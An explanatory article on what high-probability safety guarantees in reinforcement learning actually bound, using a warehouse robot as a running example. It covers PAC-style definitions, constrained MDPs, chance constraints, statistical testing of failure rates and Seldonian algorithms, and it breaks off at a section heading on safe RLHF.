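# High-probability safety guarantees in reinforcement learning and what they leave out

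## What a high-probability safety guarantee is

A high-probability safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a learning system will stay within a stated safety limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ (delta) is a small number, such as 0.05 or 0.01, that caps the chance that the system exceeds the limit. This form of guarantee comes from learning theory, and safety researchers apply it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and observing the results.

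### Reinforcement learning and safety costs

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes a state, such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs. It then selects an action, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new state, where the cycle repeats (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting this policy to collect more reward over the whole task.

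A warehouse robot, for example, might carry goods between shelves and make 1,000 moves per shift. Its state includes its position, its load, and the positions of nearby shelves and people. Each move is an action, and each delivery earns a reward.

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five ingredients:

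- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. For the robot, the state therefore has to include a person's walking direction as well as their position. In most applications the agent does not know P in advance and has to learn from experience.

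Designers add a cost function c(s, a) because reward alone does not set a safety limit. The function may equal 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, or it may measure damage. In a constrained MDP, a model that Altman introduced in 1999, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. Designers can also require a limit to hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between a self-driving car and other objects.

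For the warehouse robot, a violation is any collision with a person, and a move that ends in one has a cost of 1. The harm from a collision can range from a bruise to death. The chance that a given move ends in a collision is p, and the chance of at least one collision in a whole shift is q.

### Valiant's definition of learning

The guarantee comes from work on classification, a simpler task in which a program sorts cases into those that fit a concept and those that do not. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a program can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. Valiant's definition of success requires a learning procedure to have a high probability of producing a rule that misclassifies only a small fraction of cases. This criterion was later named "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a term that Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement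 Learning in Finite MDPs*, credit to a 1988 paper by Angluin.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains the idea through a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas are tasty from their colour and softness. The newcomer tastes a random sample and settles on a rule for judging the papayas in the market. The tolerance ε (epsilon) caps the share of future papayas that the rule may misjudge. The sample might also be unrepresentative. For example, every papaya in it might taste bad even though most on the island are good, and a rule learned from it could be badly wrong. The confidence parameter δ (delta) caps the chance of being misled in this way.

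A short calculation shows what each number costs. Suppose the newcomer begins with a list of 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and then picks any rule that fits all m papayas in the sample. A bad rule, one that misjudges more than a fraction ε of the island's papayas, fits a single random papaya with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances, some bad rule on the list survives with probability at most 1,000 × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

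m ≥ ln(1,000/δ) / ε.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the newcomer needs 116 papayas. Halving ε to 0.05 for greater accuracy doubles the sample to 231. Cutting δ tenfold to 0.001 for greater confidence, with ε still at 0.1, raises the sample only to 139.

Valiant's original definition used one adjustable number, h, to require that the procedure succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h and that the resulting rule miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. Valiant chose a single parameter for simplicity and remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise, and later definitions have two.

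The definition allows the different kinds of example to occur in any proportions, "determined arbitrarily by nature" in Valiant's phrase. Valiant illustrated this with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of S types. A person needs at most 2h(S + ln h) draws, with h = 100, to be 99 percent sure that the types not yet drawn together make up less than 1 percent of the urn. For ten types that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions in the urn.

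### From single predictions to sequences of decisions

The newcomer's predictions don't change how a papaya tastes, but a robot's moves change what it encounters next. Steier lists three difficulties in applying PAC learning to sequential decisions. First, the agent's actions influence the data it gets, so a robot that avoids the loading bay stops learning about it. Second, credit and blame spread over many decisions, since a collision may result from a turn twenty moves earlier. Third, the mix of states the agent visits shifts every time the policy changes.

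Early results showed that certain algorithms converge to the best policy as experience grows without limit but, as Strehl and colleagues point out, guaranteed nothing about performance after a finite amount of experience. Fiechter supplied the first finite result in 1994, for an agent that can reset itself to a fixed starting state, and later algorithms such as E3 and R-MAX did not need the reset. Strehl and colleagues grouped this work under the name PAC-MDP. Their definition, which builds on one by Kakade, counts the time steps at which the agent's current policy has an expected return more than ε below the best possible. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that count stays below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). These poor steps may come at any time, whereas Valiant's learner must make its mistakes during a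 learning phase.

The definition that Steier gives as the current standard goes back to a training phase followed by a finished product. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most N(ε, δ) episodes it outputs a policy π̂ that satisfies

V(π★) − V(π̂) ≤ ε.

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a shift. V(π̂) is the expected total reward of the policy the algorithm returns, and V(π★) is the expected total reward of the best policy. In an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed grows as SAH³/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and depends on δ only through log(1/δ). Halving ε therefore roughly quadruples the number of episodes, while raising the confidence by halving δ adds comparatively few.

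In that formula, ε is an amount of lost reward, but a safety guarantee can replace it with a probability of violation. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) run a trained policy many times and label each trajectory (the sequence of states in one run) as safe or unsafe. They then derive upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, at a confidence level the user picks. They label trajectories because some violations, such as a vehicle breaking a limit on average speed over a stretch of road, do not show in any single state.

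### Why safety researchers adopted the form

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) argued that the lack of high-confidence guarantees is a major reason reinforcement learning is not used in applications where a bad policy could be costly or dangerous. They called an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy performing below a baseline is at most δ. The user chooses both the baseline and δ. This definition applies to any finite data set the user has. If the data are too limited to support any new policy, the algorithm reports that it found no solution, and the user keeps the old policy.

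Users also rarely know the probability distribution behind their data. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, observed that some standard ways of building a limit into a learning algorithm require exactly that knowledge. They asked designers to satisfy a condition of this form instead:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns when trained on D, and g measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable. Only the data are random in the formula. The user has to recognise undesirable behaviour in a record of what happened, but does not need to know how likely each policy is to produce it.

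They tested their algorithm on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed metabolic simulator in place of a patient. They defined undesirable behaviour as an increase in low blood sugar relative to the existing treatment policy. Over 200 trials, the algorithm never changed the policy in a way that made low blood sugar more prevalent, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often did make it more prevalent, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. Prashant and Easwaran give a similar reason for sampling trajectories: classical verification methods require the transition probabilities, which are unknown in complex environments.

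The last attraction of a high-probability guarantee is that it does not rely on an average. Most research on reinforcement learning measures regret, the total reward that an agent loses through poor choices while it learns. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares the common measures. A bound on expected regret limits an average over all the ways that learning might go, while PAC bounds and high-probability regret bounds limit a quantile, a level that the result exceeds in at most a fraction δ of cases.

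The difference matters to anyone who will train a system once and use the resulting policy. A training procedure for the warehouse robot might produce a policy with a collision in 0.1 percent of shifts nine times in ten, and a policy with a collision in 5 percent of shifts one time in ten. The average is 0.59 percent, which satisfies an average limit of 1 percent, but a warehouse that gets the bad policy has a collision in one shift out of twenty. The procedure does not meet a guarantee that q is at most 1 percent with δ = 0.05, because it exceeds the limit one time in ten and δ allows only one time in twenty.

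### The sentence that every guarantee completes

Guarantees of this family differ in their mathematics but share a grammar:

*With probability at least 1 − δ over [a source of chance], [an event] holds for [a horizon], provided that [certain assumptions] are true.*

The horizon is the number of steps that the guarantee covers. Three of the guarantees above fill the blanks as follows.

| Guarantee | Source of chance | Event | Horizon | Assumptions |
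|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ)-PAC, as Steier defines it | The training episodes | The delivered policy's expected reward is within ε of the best | One episode of H steps | The task is an episodic MDP |
| Safe policy improvement, by Thomas and colleagues | The trajectories in the data set | The algorithm does not return a policy that performs below the baseline | One trajectory of at most T steps | The environment keeps the same starting and transition probabilities and the same reward mechanism |
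| Probably approximately safe policy, by Prashant and Easwaran | The sampled trajectories | The probability of a violation lies within the stated bounds | One trajectory | Trajectories in training represent those in deployment; all starting states are safe |

Suppose engineers finish training the warehouse robot, fix its policy, and observe it over a number of test shifts. If the results are good enough, they can state that, with probability at least 0.95 over the random draw of test shifts, the chance q that the robot collides with a person during a 1,000-move shift is at most 1 percent. This guarantee assumes that the test shifts are independent, that later shifts follow the same probabilities, and that the policy does not change.

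The 5 percent (δ) limits the chance that a lucky run of test shifts leads the engineers to certify a robot whose q is above 1 percent. The 1 percent is the limit on the chance of a collision in a future shift, and it plays the same role as ε in the papaya example. Once the tests are over, the robot's q is a fixed number that either exceeds 1 percent or does not, so Thomas and colleagues described "a policy is safe" as a statement about what people believe given the data. The robot's guarantee covers a collision of any severity at any point in the shift, though engineers could have bounded something else, such as the chance p of a collision on a single move.

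## Stating which failure is bounded, and over what chance

The warehouse engineers bounded the chance of a collision during one shift. Many theorems in safe reinforcement learning use the same phrase, "with probability at least 1 − δ", but bound something else, such as a count of poor decisions or an average cost. What a theorem guarantees depends on the event inside the probability sign and on which quantities in that event are random.

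### Counting poor steps

The PAC-MDP guarantee caps the number of steps on which a learning agent's policy is more than ε below the best. In symbols, if A_t is the policy at step t, s_t is the state and V★ is the value of the best policy, the step counts as an ε-mistake when

V^(A_t)(s_t) < V★(s_t) − ε.

If N_ε is the total number of ε-mistakes, the promise is

Pr(N_ε > F) ≤ δ,

where F is the polynomial that caps the count. The promise allows for failure because, as *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) points out, no algorithm can identify the best policy with complete confidence from a finite amount of experience.

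F can be very large. For the algorithm R-MAX, Strehl and colleagues give a bound that grows as S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. In a small warehouse with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a reward of at most 1 per move, no policy can be worth more than 10. With ε = 1, the formula gives 40 billion poor moves, or 40 million shifts. Strehl and colleagues caution that these are worst-case figures and can be too conservative for practical problems.

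The definition also doesn't limit how badly the agent acts when it makes a mistake. A move where the robot risks running someone over adds one to N_ε, and so does a move where it takes a needlessly long route. Since V measures reward, a collision matters only as far as it lowers the reward.

Some disasters add little to the count of steps that are not near-optimal. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown environment and that a learner may never recover from them. Their definition therefore compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. If the robot drives off the loading dock and cannot get back, no policy does better than any other from then on, so all its remaining steps count as near-optimal. Keeping the robot away from irreversible states requires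 a separate guarantee.

Strehl and Littman require only that the agent act well most of the time; it does not have to detect when it has learned enough. Engineers deciding when to release a robot need a guarantee about the policy that the algorithm returns. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) defines this guarantee separately, as best-policy identification.

### Holding for every ε at once

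The user of a PAC-MDP algorithm fixes ε in advance. Dann and colleagues observed that an algorithm can therefore satisfy the PAC-MDP definition and still fall more than ε/2 short of the best policy in every episode. Many algorithms do this because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

Their remedy, uniform-PAC, puts every ε inside the probability sign:

Pr(N_ε > F(1/ε) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ.

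Here N_ε counts episodes instead of steps, and F also depends on the size of the problem and on log(1/δ). Suppose that for some task F(1/ε) = 100/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 10,000 episodes fall short by more than 0.1, at most 100 by more than 1, and at most one by more than 10. The limits hold for every ε at once, so with the same probability the agent's policies converge to the best one.

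A Uniform-PAC bound limits mistakes according to their size, whereas a regret bound limits only their total. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can add up to the same regret. But each mistake is still measured as the difference in expected reward between the best available policy and the one used, so an episode in which a patient reacts severely under the best available policy does not count as a mistake.

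Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to constrained MDPs in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. They count the episodes in which the policy earns too little and, separately, the episodes in which it misses a constraint by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, both counts stay below a polynomial bound for every ε. In a simple test problem, their algorithm converged to an optimal policy, while the algorithms they compared it with did not converge and some oscillated. This convergence is more useful to an engineer than the bound on the counts, which grows as H²⁵/ε⁷, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For a 1,000-move shift, H²⁵ is 10⁷⁵.

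### Keeping the expected cost within a limit

A guarantee can also cover every policy that the agent runs while it learns. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, define the cost of a policy π as its long-run average,

C(π) = lim (T → ∞) E[(1/T) × (c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)))],

and call an algorithm δ-safe if

Pr(C(π_t) ≤ d for every step t) ≥ 1 − δ,

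where π_t is the policy in use at step t and d is the limit.

Their algorithm, C-UCRL, is for an agent that knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs, like a Mars rover that knows how it moves but not how hazardous each place is. The agent estimates the mean cost of every action in every state and adds a margin to each estimate. The margin shrinks as the agent gathers observations and widens if the user asks for a smaller δ. The agent then picks the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within d even at the inflated costs. If every true mean cost lies below its inflated estimate, every policy the agent picks meets the limit. The chance that misleading data push some inflated estimate below the true mean cost is at most δ.

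The E in the definition of C(π) denotes an average over everything that might happen when the agent runs π, so a δ-safe algorithm can satisfy its guarantee while individual steps and runs exceed the limit. Zheng and Ratliff's simplest test has one state and two actions. The first action earns more reward, but its mean cost is above the limit. The best policy that meets the constraint still takes that action 75 percent of the time, and takes the lower-cost action otherwise to keep the average within the limit.

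*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains an even clearer example. Each time the agent goes left, it collects one unit of reward and one unit of damage. Once it goes right, it collects no more of either. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The chance that it goes left at least six times is (5/6)⁶, or about 33 percent, so about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage even though the expected damage is exactly 5. A policy that always goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward, and its damage never exceeds 5.

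Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this gap in trained agents. They gave five standard algorithms a budget of 25 units of cost per episode on simulated navigation tasks. On one task, policies trained with the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but the mean over their worst tenth of episodes (the conditional value at risk) was 139.

### Limiting the chance that a single run fails

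A chance constraint applies to the run itself. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, write it as

Pr(total cost of the run ≥ α) ≤ β.

The total cost here is undiscounted because, in engineering, a future threat often matters as much as a present one. For the warehouse robot, it is the number of collisions in a shift. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.01 gives the requirement that q be at most 1 percent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the strictest version, in which the run must stay within its cost limit with probability 1.

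An expected-cost limit does restrict how often single runs can be costly. If costs are never negative and a policy's expected cost is at most d, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a run costing k or more is at most d/k. If the robot averages at most 0.01 collisions per shift, then q is at most 1 percent. With a budget of 25, as in Tetteh and Fleming's tasks, the inequality allows a quarter of all episodes to cost 100. A limit on q, however, does not ensure that the expected-cost limit is met. A robot that has a bad shift only 0.5 percent of the time, but hits ten people in each, meets the chance constraint while averaging 0.05 collisions per shift.

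Algorithms sometimes replace a chance constraint with an easier one. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts from a chance constraint and relaxes it to a condition on the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over all steps. The relaxed condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A robot that has exactly one collision in every shift can be safe on 99.9 percent of its moves, but q, its chance of a collision during a shift, is 100 percent.

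The notation adds to the confusion. In that paper, a "(1 − δ)-safe" policy keeps a run safe with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is a limit on q. In Zheng and Ratliff's "δ-safe" algorithm, δ is a limit on the chance that the data mislead the agent.

### Luck in the data and luck in the run

A single theorem can contain both chances. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a robot to stay in a safe set for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. They write the constraint as V₁ ≤ 0, where

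V₁ = (1 − δ) − Pr(the whole run is safe) = q − δ.

The training algorithm has to estimate V₁ from trial runs, which may be unrepresentative. Mestres and colleagues therefore use δ̄ for the chance that the estimates at any one update are misleading. If the initial policy is safe and certain technical conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄ every policy over K updates satisfies V₁ ≤ c̄, where c̄ is a margin for estimation error. With δ = 0.01, c̄ = 0.002, K = 100 and δ̄ = 0.0005, there is at least a 95 percent chance, over the randomness of the trial runs, that every policy in training has a q of at most 1.2 percent, where q is a probability over the randomness of a later run.

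The warehouse certificate has the same two layers, with 95 percent confidence that q is at most 1 percent. Suppose a robot that fails the test stays parked. Before the engineers collect any data, what is the chance that the robot will have a collision in its first shift after the test?

At most 5 percent of the data sets they might draw lead to a false certificate. In the worst case, a robot with a false certificate has a collision in every shift. After any other data set, either the certificate is true and the chance of a collision is at most 1 percent, or there is no certificate and the robot does not move. The chance of a collision, averaged over data sets, is therefore at most

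0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

or 5.95 percent. This is almost six times the 1 percent on the certificate.

Most of the total comes from δ. Tightening the limit on q tenfold, to 0.1 percent, lowers the total only to 5.1 percent, whereas cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers it to 1.1 percent. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a policy that wrongly passes the test fails every time, which is unlikely. If the engineers know from other evidence that q cannot exceed 5 percent, the total falls to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.2 percent.

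The two kinds of luck also behave differently over time. Each shift brings a new draw of people, loads and routes, so a good shift may well follow a bad one. But the test data are drawn only once, so if they were misleading, the certificate is false on every later shift. If the company copies the policy to 100 robots, the certificate is false for all of them.

### Why 95 percent is not the chance that this robot is safe

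A manager cannot conclude from the robot's certificate that the robot is safe with 95 percent probability. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a PAC algorithm as one that, for every MDP in a given class, succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition fixes the environment first, then takes the probability over the data that environment might produce. This is the frequentist reading, in which δ bounds a procedure's error rate across repeated data sets. In the warehouse certificate, likewise, the robot's q is fixed and the test shifts are random.

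Supporting the manager's sentence requires a Bayesian calculation. The calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of q was before the test. Updating the prior with the test results D gives Pr(q ≤ 0.01 | D), the probability that q is at most 0.01 for this robot, given those results.

The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies, where an unsafe policy (one with q above 1 percent) has a 5 percent chance of passing and a safe one has a 75 percent chance.

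| Policies tested | Unsafe policies that pass | Safe policies that pass | Share of certified policies that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 unsafe, 100 safe | 45 | 75 | 37.5% |
| 100 unsafe, 900 safe | 5 | 675 | 0.7% |

Both rows use the same test and the same δ. They differ only in the mix of policies going into the test, and a frequentist guarantee does not depend on any assumption about that mix. For the same reason, 5.95 percent is an average that includes the cases in which the robot stayed parked, not the collision rate among certified robots.

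The frequentist guarantee needs no prior and holds even in the least favourable environment that the assumptions allow, but it does not answer the manager's question. The Bayesian answer depends on the prior, and a company whose training method is new may have little to base one on. Bayesian learning is also hard to compute. Strehl and colleagues note that finding the policy with the highest expected reward under a known prior over MDPs is tractable only in highly specialised cases. Dann and colleagues set aside guarantees that hold only on average over a distribution of problems, and the other theorems in this section are frequentist too. A company that has kept records of how its earlier policies performed can use those records as a rough prior and report both the frequentist and Bayesian figures.

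### Four questions to put to a theorem

1. Which event does the theorem bound? If there is an expectation inside the event, the promise concerns a policy's average and not what happens in a run. Names can mislead here. "Episode-wise safety", in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), means that the constraint holds in every episode, but the constraint applies to the policy that the agent uses in that episode. As in other constrained MDPs, it limits an expected total, which an unlucky episode can exceed.

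2. Which randomness does the probability cover? Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every policy their algorithm runs meets an expected-cost limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that noisy data mislead the agent's model of its environment. The other covers the algorithm's own random choices, since it draws a finite set of possible environments and needs at least one to be close to the truth. Luck in a later run appears in neither, because the expected cost has already averaged over it.

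3. Does the promise hold during learning, or only afterwards? Vignola and colleagues cover every episode as well as the final policy. Liu and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, guarantee the policy that their algorithm returns. If the user accepts a violation of up to ε in that policy, the number of learning episodes grows as SAH³/ε². If the user accepts none, it grows as SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. A warehouse that trains its robot in simulation may need only a promise about the returned policy, but one that trains it among staff needs the promise to hold from the first shift.

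4. How long does the promise last? The probability in the theorem by Mestres and colleagues falls with every update. With δ̄ = 0.0005 it is 95 percent after 100 updates and reaches zero at 2,000, where the theorem no longer promises anything. Zheng and Ratliff's promise has no end date, but the cost it limits is an average over an infinitely long run. A robot can satisfy that limit and still go over it in any particular shift of 1,000 moves.

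## Bounding a failure rate from test runs

The most direct way to obtain a guarantee about a policy's failure rate is to test the finished policy. For the warehouse robot, the procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that nothing about it changes during the test or afterwards.
2. Run it for a number of fresh shifts that played no part in its training.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound U, a number that falls below the true q for at most a fraction δ of the data sets the test might produce.
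4. Release the policy only if U is at or below the limit of 1 percent.

The shifts have to be fresh because engineers tend to choose policies that did well in training. A policy's record on the shifts used to choose it will usually look better than its true q.

Freezing the policy matters because retraining the robot produces a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an attempt to repair software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault can make the system. If the engineers retrain the robot after a collision, they have to start counting clean shifts again.

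### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the engineers observe n independent shifts, and a fraction q̂ of them include a collision. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance that q̂ is too low by ε or more:

Pr(q ≥ q̂ + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With this many shifts, U = q̂ + ε is a valid upper bound at confidence 1 − δ. For a margin of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the engineers need 14,979 shifts. As with the papayas, reducing the margin requires far more additional data than raising the confidence. Cutting δ to one in a million raises the number only to 69,078, whereas cutting ε to 0.001 multiplies either number by 100.

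One robot working three shifts a day would take almost 14 years to complete 14,979 shifts. Hoeffding's inequality requires this many shifts because it holds for every value of q, including values near 50 percent, where results vary most from one sample to the next. When failures are rare, a more exact calculation requires far less data.

The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. If the true collision rate is q, the chance of n clean shifts in a row is (1 − q)^n. The engineers want this chance to be at most δ whenever q is above their limit, so they need

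n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − q),

with q set to the limit. For a limit of 1 percent and δ = 0.05, this is 299 clean shifts, or 100 days' work for one robot. At 95 percent confidence, a convenient approximation is 3 divided by the limit.

| Test | Runs at δ = 0.05 | Runs at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, margin of 0.01 | 14,979 | 69,078 |
| Hoeffding, margin of 0.001 | 1,497,867 | 6,907,756 |
| No failures, q at most 0.01 | 299 | 1,375 |
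| No failures, q at most 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 |

In the zero-failure test, a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many runs, instead of a hundred times.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good robots. A robot with a q of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one collision in 299 shifts. The engineers can reject fewer good robots by running a longer test that tolerates a few failures. If they run 773 shifts and allow collisions in up to three, a robot with a q of 1 percent still passes only 5 percent of the time, but one with a q of 0.1 percent passes 99 percent of the time. They have to fix the number of shifts and permitted failures in advance, because repeating the test until a robot passes gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

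### Failures too rare to test for

A limit of 1 percent per shift is lenient for a machine that can kill someone. Aviation engineers commonly require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

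Testing cannot show that a system has only a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, because the tests would take too long. Butler and Finelli (1993) considered such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. The expected wait is 114,000 years with ten copies, which they considered about the most that testers of such expensive systems could usually afford, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

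Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Using data from an earlier experiment on six programs, they estimated that one program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day if each test takes a tenth of a second, because the expected wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so there is little idle time to skip.

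Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run another t hours without failure is only 50 percent. Under the same prior, if the warehouse robot has worked 299 shifts without a collision, it has a 1 in 300 chance of a collision in the next shift and a 50 percent chance of at least one in the next 299.

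A strong prior can support a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. For example, an observer who wants to conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing begins.

Such a belief needs its own evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources weak. Suppose a company's development method has met the reliability target in all n of its past projects. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will miss the target. Mathematical proofs of correctness can help, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

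*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, even though the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### The evidence from driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about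 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's main comparison with human drivers combines deaths and serious injuries. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, more than 30 times what Waymo has driven.

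The evidence is much stronger for deaths and serious injuries combined, because serious injuries are more common than deaths. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Even the 95 percent upper bound on Waymo's rate, about 0.03 per million miles, is well below the human rate of 0.21.

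The figures for individual cities show how much a clean record depends on its length:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% upper bound (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The upper bounds here are 3 divided by the miles driven. Austin's clean record is long enough to put Waymo's rate below the human one at 95 percent confidence. In Atlanta, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of the same clean record, so that record is too short to support the same conclusion. The totals also combine miles driven by successive software releases, so none of these figures is a test of a single fixed policy.

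Some safety engineers think it is too demanding to count test miles as if there were no prior confidence in the vehicle. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to start a trial, but the final number then depends on how well the developers can justify their initial confidence.

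### Seldonian algorithms

In the four-step procedure, the engineers test a policy after a separate algorithm has produced it. A Seldonian algorithm includes the test, so the guarantee covers whatever the algorithm returns. An algorithm is Seldonian if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a solution for which g, the measure of undesirable behaviour, is at or below zero. The insulin experiment relies on the same condition. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues named these algorithms after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017).

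The user, who may be a doctor or a university administrator, chooses g and δ, and can impose several such limits at once. The designer must ensure that the algorithm meets them. Thomas and colleagues state that the framework does not help with harmful behaviour that the user never thought of.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data at random into a candidate set and a safety set.
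2. It uses the candidate set to search for the best solution that seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the safety set, which the search has not touched, to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that one candidate.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at or below zero, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

A larger safety set gives a tighter bound, so a good candidate is more likely to pass, but it leaves less data for finding one.

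Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on university admissions. They predicted the grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exam scores, and defined undesirable behaviour as a large difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the two average errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 percent confidence.

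"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. An algorithm that always returned it would satisfy every safety limit but be useless, so a buyer needs to know how often an algorithm returns a solution as well as the δ it guarantees. The definition also assumes that the user has a safe fallback. A hospital's existing insulin policy may be one, but a company whose product is already causing harm has none.

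### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

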